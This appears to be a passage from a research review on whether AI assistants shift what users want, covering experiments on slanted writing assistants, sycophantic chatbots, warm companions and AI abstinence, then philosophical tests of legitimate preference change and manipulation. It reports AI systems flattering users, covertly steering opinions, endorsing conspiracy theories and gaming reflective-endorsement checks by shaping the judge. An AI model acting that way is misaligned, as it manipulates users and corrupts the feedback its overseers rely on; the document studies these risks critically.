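People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good for society. Some of them were saving effort, since the effect was largest among those who finished quickly, but the effect remained among people who took four to six minutes. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with their assistant, more than half called its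 suggestions balanced and reasonable.

The survey measured stated attitudes a few minutes after the task. A person who has just written several sentences in favour of something may find it easier to think of points for it, and the effect could fade by the next day.

The group has since extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two experiments on 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that neither warning people beforehand nor explaining the bias afterwards reduced the shift.

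These answers are closer to preferences, because someone who opposes the death penalty ranks one policy above another. But a survey that records only a person's conclusion can't show whether new facts or new values changed it.

### Flattering assistants

Many AI models tend to agree with their users and praise them, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Some talked to a flattering version and others to one less likely to take their side.

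After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the flattering version of the AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. The version of the paper published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that even a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict.

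These are changes in participants' beliefs about who was right and in what they said they intended to do. Nobody checked whether they later apologised. In an experiment with written scenarios, the comparison group read an answer that sided with people who thought the user was wrong, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by adding a neutral assistant that neither agreed nor disagreed. The study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal problems with an assistant in 12 sessions, and the rest were assigned no AI. Each week, those with an assistant said how inclined they were to take personal problems to it, and how inclined to take them to close friends and family.

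Everyone with an assistant was therefore ranking two sources of advice, which makes this one of the few studies to measure something like a preference. People with the flattering assistant still leaned towards friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than people with the neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with others.

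The difference in ranking appeared early and persisted, as we would expect if people had simply learned that one assistant was pleasanter to talk to, with no change in what they wanted from advice. The lower satisfaction with other people is harder to explain this way. Ibrahim and colleagues think that people who feel well understood by an AI judge their friends by a higher standard. In their data, the fall in satisfaction most closely tracked the narrowing gap between how understood people felt by the AI and by other humans.

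The weekly question was about a particular assistant, so the group without an AI could not answer it. As a result, the study doesn't show how much a neutral assistant changes people's ranking.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant without being told which was which. Afterwards, 54.6 per cent said they would like to continue with the flattering one, so an assistant trained on such choices would learn to flatter. Those who chose it said that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

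### Liking an AI companion less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction wanting can increase even as liking decreases. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this split in a trial where 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

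The researchers controlled the model's warmth by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. Adding more of the pattern made the model joke, express emotion and show a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Each participant talked to one of five versions.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Ratings from a first conversation, which developers often use in training, would overstate how much people will enjoy a warm assistant after a month.

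The results for wanting were different. People with the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. At the end of the trial, they were also almost 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In a parallel study, people who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later. The effects were largest with a moderately warm model, slightly warmer than the typical model released in 2025.

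In the trial, 23 per cent of participants came to want their AI more while liking it less. Warmth does not explain all of these cases. The researchers estimate that 23 people would have to use a warm version instead of a cold one for one more person to show the pattern, so it must have been nearly as common among people with cold versions. Some people may also have shown the pattern because their ratings happened to drift, as the kidney answers did.

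The change in intentions is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. It resembles an endogenous preference change caused by the AI, but it is only a stated intention, and nobody checked whether people later sought a companion. A month of conversations with the warm versions had no detectable benefit for people's emotional or social health. The comparison with cold versions can't show the effect of regular AI use itself, because there was no randomly assigned group without an AI. People who had a single conversation came from the same pool, but they were not randomly assigned to that study.

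### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for 14 days and others for one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 services. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks rather than companionship.

The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help with things they would otherwise have asked an AI about, such as recipes. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, and said they were using AI less.

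Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups, so the records don't confirm the lower use. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference, people may have cut down on other assistants, or they may have misjudged how much they used ChatGPT. The evidence of a habit is therefore weaker than in the earlier social media experiment, where measured use stayed lower after the payments ended.

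The participants had all agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who depend on it heavily may be missing from the sample. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26 per cent) than the two-week group (14 per cent), although the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this.

Zhao and colleagues measured feelings and behaviour. Someone might feel less lonely a fortnight later because they had come to prefer asking people for help, or just because they had got back in touch with a friend. Researchers could learn more by asking participants, before and after the break, how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for another week. A lower amount after the break would suggest that they had come to value AI less.

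### Evidence from ordinary use

Researchers pay participants in experiments to follow instructions, so it is also useful to study how people use AI when nobody is paying them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values.

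Severe risks of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages that users seemed to send unchanged, or called somebody's partner "toxic".

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found signs of false beliefs in about one conversation in 2,000, including cases where people had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. They found signs that someone had acted against their own values in about one in 5,500. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote and then regretted it because the words did not sound like them.

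The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgements had actually been distorted. This is weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen, because they could see only single conversations and relied on signs such as regret. Someone like Alice, who is content with her fast food, would show no regret, so the search would miss her.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe risks a thumbs up more often than usual. This feedback from real users creates the same incentive that Williams and colleagues built into their simulation. The ratings don't show that these users were exploited, since some people may sincerely want to be told what to do.

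Another concern is that AI advice makes people more conventional. CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* reported in June 2026 on research by Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School. Matz argues that language models predict whatever is most likely, so their suggestions for a film or a wall colour tend towards the average. People who follow such suggestions will behave more conventionally, but their tastes need not change. They might come to like what they chose, as people in experiments on choice often do, or they might get bored with it. To find out, researchers would have to see what people pick when they no longer have the advice.

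### What a test of changed preferences would need

| Study | What the researchers measured | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues | Moral choices, with no AI influence | Up to two weeks |
| Williams and colleagues | Behaviour of a model trained on simulated users | No real users |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Opinions in a written post, then stated attitudes | Minutes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Belief about who was right, and intentions | One conversation |
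| Ibrahim and colleagues | Stated preference between sources of advice, and social satisfaction | Three weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Liking, sadness at parting, and intentions | Four weeks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Loneliness, socialising and use of AI | Two weeks without AI and two weeks after |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of changed beliefs, values and actions | Single conversations |

Four weeks is short compared with the years people will use these systems. Habits can take longer than that to form, and so can the ordinary changes of mind that researchers would have to separate from an AI system's influence. A longer trial would need a randomly chosen group without AI, or at least without the kind of assistant being tested. Zhao and colleagues point out that such groups are getting harder to recruit because more and more people use AI. Taking it away from existing users is only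 a partial substitute, because two weeks may not be long enough to reverse any changes that years of use have made to their tastes.

We also learn little from these studies about whether people would approve of a change in their preferences if they thought about how it came about (reflective endorsement). The closest thing to a measure is the regret some Claude users expressed, which researchers could see only when users typed it into the conversation. In a trial, researchers could ask participants at the start which changes in themselves they would welcome. At the end, they could show participants how their choices had changed and what the assistant had told them, and ask whether they stood by their new preferences. The answers from the start matter because the assistant can't yet have influenced them.

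## Which changes to follow and which influence to rule out

Suppose a trial like this shows that an assistant has changed what Alice wants. The developers have to decide whether the assistant should serve her new preferences and whether to let it change people this way again. The two answers can differ. Pettigrew imagines a government that covertly pushes him into adopting a child with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad of the pressure even after he learns about it. The government did wrong, but someone who now helps him plan his week should take his love for the child as seriously as any other parent's.

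Researchers have proposed several tests of whether a change in preferences is legitimate. Most are more useful either for deciding which changes to follow or for deciding which influence to rule out.

### What a better-informed person would want

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that giving Fred box A would not help him, and that a helper should follow his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should similarly work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree.

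Such predictions can go badly wrong, and Yudkowsky described three warning signs. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one but complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Someone helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily accept, and if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that.

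Yudkowsky argued that a powerful AI should give more weight to warnings from our predicted future selves than to their recommendations. If our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI has a reason not to destroy the cheesecake we have, but no reason to fill our lives with it. If the prediction is too uncertain, the AI should stop or ask for help rather than guess.

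The test works well for factual mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis, but less well when someone has to decide which ways of thinking are mistakes. Suppose an employer nudges a worker to raise their pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month. Without the nudge, the worker would have kept it at £140 because they care little about their retired self. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, points out that whether the worker would approve of the nudge if they reasoned perfectly depends on whether it is irrational to care little about the distant future, and experts disagree about that. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects more generally that people have no stable preference ranking that anyone could recover by correcting their errors.

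Yudkowsky's caution about distance answers part of this, because a helper can correct plain mistakes and leave the rest alone. But then the test gives little guidance on fundamental changes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls informed preferences a partial solution for this reason. If Alice comes to care more about comfort than about a long life, neither her old nor her new preferences are necessarily better informed.

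### Asking before, after or both

Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges requires only that people approve afterwards, so the covert adoption passes it. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) add that people may be happy with a life-changing decision whichever way it goes, and then their approval can't show which way was better. They think measures of welfare might settle some of these cases.

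Asking beforehand blocks the covert adoption, because Pettigrew was firmly against adopting. But it gives strange results as a test of which preferences to follow. Many philosophers hold that people are autonomous only if they would endorse their own preferences on reflection, and Pettigrew asks when they must endorse them. If it is enough to endorse a preference while you have it, an addict can count as autonomous. If you must also have endorsed it earlier, many new parents don't count, because before the child arrived they would not have endorsed what they now want.

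It seems natural to require that a person approve of a change in their preferences both before and after it happens. Pettigrew considers this rule but prefers his weighted sum. One problem is that the rule would stop a friend from dragging you to an opera that you expect to hate and end up loving. The rule is more reasonable as a limit on AI systems, because they influence far more people than a friend does and can ask first, which lets people who like surprises say so.

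### Preferences about preferences

A person's answer to such a question is a meta-preference. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that any ethical account of preference change needs meta-preferences. They also describe preferences about how one's preferences change. For example, someone might be glad to learn to like jazz from a friend, but not from subliminal messages.

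They argue that even informed preferences depend on meta-preferences, because people have to want to be guided by what they would choose when calm and well informed. Some people feel instead that their real preferences show when they are emotional.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply this to the proposed limits on recommenders. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. He would benefit from a system that taught him to enjoy mushrooms, but a system that protected his present tastes would leave him with a dislike he doesn't want. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should predict how an item might change the user and ask permission, much as film ratings warn viewers before they watch. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that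 someone who has watched several 1970s musicals could say whether they reflect a real taste or a passing whim.

Meta-preferences can be mistaken too. A man whose upbringing taught him to be ashamed of dancing may wish he didn't enjoy it, and it is hard to see why an assistant should favor that wish over his enjoyment. Franklin and colleagues accept that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but this means someone has to weigh the two.

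A more serious problem is that meta-preferences often change along with ordinary preferences. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable, but concede that a recommender could change someone's meta-preferences first and then get permission for everything else. The best defence is to rely on the meta-preferences the person reported at the start. These are a good guide to which influence to allow, but a worse guide to which preferences to follow ten years later, because by then the person may have had good reasons to revise them.

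### How the change came about

Ammann (2023) opens *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts, with *1. Premise one*, which argues that human values are malleable. The series then argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor hinder legitimate ones. The second requirement rules out value lock-in, which a ban on influence alone would allow.

For Ammann, whether a change in values is legitimate depends on how it happens, whatever the new values are. Suppose two people come to love jazz. One gets curious and goes to concerts, while the other joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The first person directs the change and could stop at any point, but the second could not. A recommender that keeps suggesting jazz videos falls in between, because nobody forces the viewer to watch, but the viewer never set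 out to change and may find it hard to stop.

Parenthood is a difficult case for this account because nobody can stop halfway, yet we would not call a new parent's love illegitimate. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point that needs further work, and allows that legitimacy comes in degrees. Perhaps it is enough that the parent chose to begin, knowing there was no way back. A harder problem is that if a system led Alice to a new outlook by small steps she took willingly, she would feel in charge throughout.

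### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, and the same value can support different preferences as circumstances change. A woman may order pizza every Friday because she values evenings with her friends. If her friends move away, an assistant that keeps ordering pizza serves her old preference but not the value behind it.

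One proposal is to have AI systems follow norms suited to their roles. Its proponents point out that much current training already does this. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge how well each answer follows the instructions or whether it is harmful, not which answer they would enjoy. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be what a good assistant does. A good assistant admits that it may be wrong about what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It also respects other people's interests and lets its user's values change without manipulating or restricting them.

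On this view, Alice's assistant should remind her of her original request, tell her what it knows about her health, and not soothe her to earn a better rating. It is less clear whether the assistant should order the burger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, which favours refusing if the burger is a lapse. They also say that values should be free to change, which favours ordering it if her values have changed. The assistant still has to find out which it is. They cite Ammann for the difference between acceptable and unacceptable change, so their proposal relies on a test of the process by which values change.

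A defender could reply that human professionals manage without a theory of legitimate change. A lawyer, for example, follows a client's latest instructions if the client is competent to give them. But a lawyer usually sees a client a few times a year and has little effect on what the client wants from life, while an assistant may talk to its user every day. Someone also has to write the assistant's norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to agree on them, but people may disagree about whether a good assistant should hold its user to old resolutions.

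### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and propose limits on how the systems do it. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. For example, Alice might want a burger tonight, aim to lower her blood pressure, think of herself as someone who looks after her body, and value security.

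Their model separates a system's actions from its designers' choices about presentation, so researchers could test which of the two is changing users' tastes. In a food app, the system picks restaurants and the designers make "order again" the biggest button, so researchers could vary the button while keeping the recommendations the same. The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the system chooses its own wording.

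The system tries to improve the person's estimated well-being over the whole interaction, using only policies that meet certain constraints. One constraint limits the total conflict between the four layers over time. An assistant that keeps tempting Alice away from her goals would violate it. Kanwal and Tran suggest resolving such conflicts by adjusting practical goals to fit deeper commitments, but their formula does not require this, so the assistant could also reduce the conflict by persuading Alice to stop caring about her health.

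Under another constraint, epistemic integrity, a system must not be expected to increase the factual errors on which someone's preferences depend. This rules out telling Alice that burgers are harmless, but it allows a year of true remarks about how good they taste, which could change what she thinks about without making her beliefs less accurate.

Kanwal and Tran write their limits on influence, which are meant to guard against manipulation, as

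$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t$$

Δ_t is the gap at time t between the preferences we would expect with the system and those under a baseline policy. B is the total budget for influence, and δ_max is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

Suppose we measure Alice's preferences by how often she would choose fast food when a healthy meal is just as easy to get. Under the baseline, she would choose it 20 per cent of the time. With the assistant, that rises by 2 percentage points a month for five months and then stays at 30 per cent. The monthly gaps from the baseline add up to 30 points over the first five months, and each later month adds another 10, so a budget of 100 points runs out after a year. A lasting change eventually uses up any fixed budget, even if Alice is delighted with it.

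Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control how fast preferences change, but as written it controls only how far they change. With δ_max at 10 points, a jump from 20 to 30 per cent in a single month would also pass. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each gap with the one before.

The final constraint, empowerment, applies when the system is unsure what someone wants. The less certain it is, the more it should keep their options open, including the option to become someone with different preferences. Yudkowsky's proposal similarly leaves choices open where humanity's future wishes are hard to predict.

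Kanwal and Tran admit that doing nothing is a poor baseline for someone whose preferences come from addiction or discrimination, since that person may need help to change. In education, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. They also think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a tool that people use briefly would need far fewer checks than a companion they talk to every day.

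### A judge that the system can shape

The remaining constraint is reflective endorsement. It requires that

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\le\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here τ is everything that happened, including how the person changed, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end. D_refl measures their dissatisfaction when they look back, and ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the rule allows.

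The system can influence θ_T, so it can influence the verdict. Suppose Alice's assistant could either encourage her to eat well or soothe her worries. Encouraging her would give her a well-being of 80, and she would end up healthier but a little annoyed about the dinners she missed, with a dissatisfaction of 3. Soothing her would give her a well-being of 60, and she would end up content, with a dissatisfaction of 0. If the limit on dissatisfaction is 2, the assistant may only soothe her, although this leaves her worse off.

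An assistant could also receive a good verdict by making healthy food harder to get. Kanwal and Tran count someone as dissatisfied if they would prefer a "readily available" change to what happened. With fewer changes readily available, her measured dissatisfaction could fall even if her tastes stayed the same.

They mention that one could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. This would help only if the period included Alice's views from before the assistant influenced her. Otherwise the other constraints would have to protect her, and slow, truthful soothing violates neither the rule on factual errors nor a generous limit on influence. Checking for endorsement at the end helps catch changes that people come to regret, but it misses any change that also removes the regret.

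### What counts as manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found no agreed definition of manipulation by AI systems. They describe four features that definitions draw on.

The first condition is an incentive, which exists when training rewards the system for changing people. This isn't enough, because the system may never learn to exploit the reward. The second condition is intent. A system intends to influence someone if it behaves as if it were planning for the influence to serve its objective, whether or not it is conscious. Researchers could test this by changing how people respond to the system. If it keeps adapting in ways that preserve its influence, the influence is unlikely to be accidental.

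Covertness, the third feature, means that people don't realise how the system is trying to change them. If someone knows about the influence, Carroll and colleagues would call it persuasion when the person agrees to it and coercion when they don't. The last feature is harm, which is hard to apply when the influence changes the person's idea of what is harmful. People also dispute whether manipulation has to be harmful. Far more people register as organ donors when registration is the default, and some would call that default a beneficial manipulation.

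The first three features suggest a definition close to the one in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which covers AI systems that covertly steer people towards an objective hidden from them. But manipulation doesn't have to be covert. Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even when they know how it works. Someone may understand why an app is hard to put down and still be unable to stop using it. This isn't ordinary coercion either, since they are free to close the app. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against relying on it too much.

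Consent is a better test. An AI system manipulates someone if it systematically changes what they believe, want or do, in a way that serves its own objective, without their informed agreement. A line buried in the terms of service would not count as informed agreement. The definition covers both the hidden influence and the app, but not software that a student has asked to make them better at maths, even though that software is rewarded for changing the student.

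Carroll and colleagues recommend taking precautions before anyone settles the definition. Developers can remove rewards for changing people and explain their systems better. Companies can let outsiders audit them, though they have little reason to invite bad publicity. Auditors sometimes use fake accounts, which can show what a system recommends but not how it changes people, because fake users have no preferences to change.

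Another suggestion is to ask people directly. A social media company could ask users how much time they want to spend on its site next month, and ask later whether they approve of how they have changed. Some users would want to spend less time there than the company would like, so the company shouldn't be the only one to see the answers. Researchers have also begun to test warnings. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface that tells users about manipulation during a conversation, and reports a test that used changes in belief to measure whether the interface protects them.

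### Three versions of Alice

In each version, Alice makes her original request. Two years later she tells her assistant to forget her rule about unhealthy food and order a burger.

In the first version, she began buying burgers on late shifts, and each one made the next more tempting. She wishes she didn't crave them. In the second, the only healthy restaurants that delivered to her have closed. She missed them at first but now says the food was never much good. In the third, she has a baby and would rather spend her evenings with the child than plan meals, and her own diet matters less to her than it did.

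The table shows whether each test favours following her new preference.

| Test | Craving | Lost options | New child |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a better-informed Alice would want | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |
| Approval beforehand | No | No | Perhaps not |
| Approval afterwards | Depends when she is asked | Yes | Yes |
| Meta-preferences | No | Yes, if these have adapted too | Yes |
| A process she directed | Only partly | No | Mostly |
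| Norms of a good assistant | Remind her of the rule | Look for new options | Yes, after checking |

Most tests support keeping the original rule during the craving, but they differ on how firmly to enforce it. Under Yudkowsky's standard for friends, the assistant should order the burger because Alice has heard the argument. But she expected the craving and asked the assistant to refuse. Pettigrew notes that binding a later self removes an option, which many philosophers regard as a loss of autonomy for that self, though the person as a whole may still be directing their own life. The loss here is small because Alice can order the burger herself, so the assistant should probably refuse. If she asks over breakfast to drop the rule starting next month, it should agree.

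The tests conflict most in the case of the lost options. Alice is content and has no false beliefs, but she had no say in the closures that changed her tastes. A limit on influence even discourages the assistant from reviving her interest in vegetables, because she would have lost it even if the assistant had done nothing. Empowerment supports reviving it. The assistant could order tonight's burger, but also find another restaurant or an easy recipe and see whether she tries it.

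When a new child changes Alice's preferences, prior approval is the only test that clearly counts against following the change, which is a reason to doubt that test. As Paul argued, Alice could not have known what parenthood would be like, so her earlier views deserve less weight. The assistant should still ask what she wants now, because a mother with health problems may care less about cooking but more about living to see her child grow up.

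An assistant that learns from Alice's orders needs to know which of these cases applies. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent choices more weight when a change is legitimate, and using methods that resist noise when people are merely inconsistent. Either method could be a mistake in the wrong case. For example, giving recent orders more weight suits the new mother, but it would teach the assistant to feed the craving.

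Now suppose the assistant caused each change. It kept suggesting burgers because Alice rated them highly, hid healthy restaurants because their deliveries were slow, or filled her evenings with happy stories about babies because parents use it more. Her approval afterwards and her present meta-preferences could be the same as in the original cases, so tests based on them would give the same results, but a test of the process would not. If she never agreed to the influence, all three cases fit the definition of manipulation.

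The assistant should still help the new mother care for her child. For Alice, it should list the hidden restaurants again and stop suggesting burgers. Its developers should also not train it on the ratings Alice gave after the change, because those ratings reflect her contentment and would reward the assistant for having changed her.
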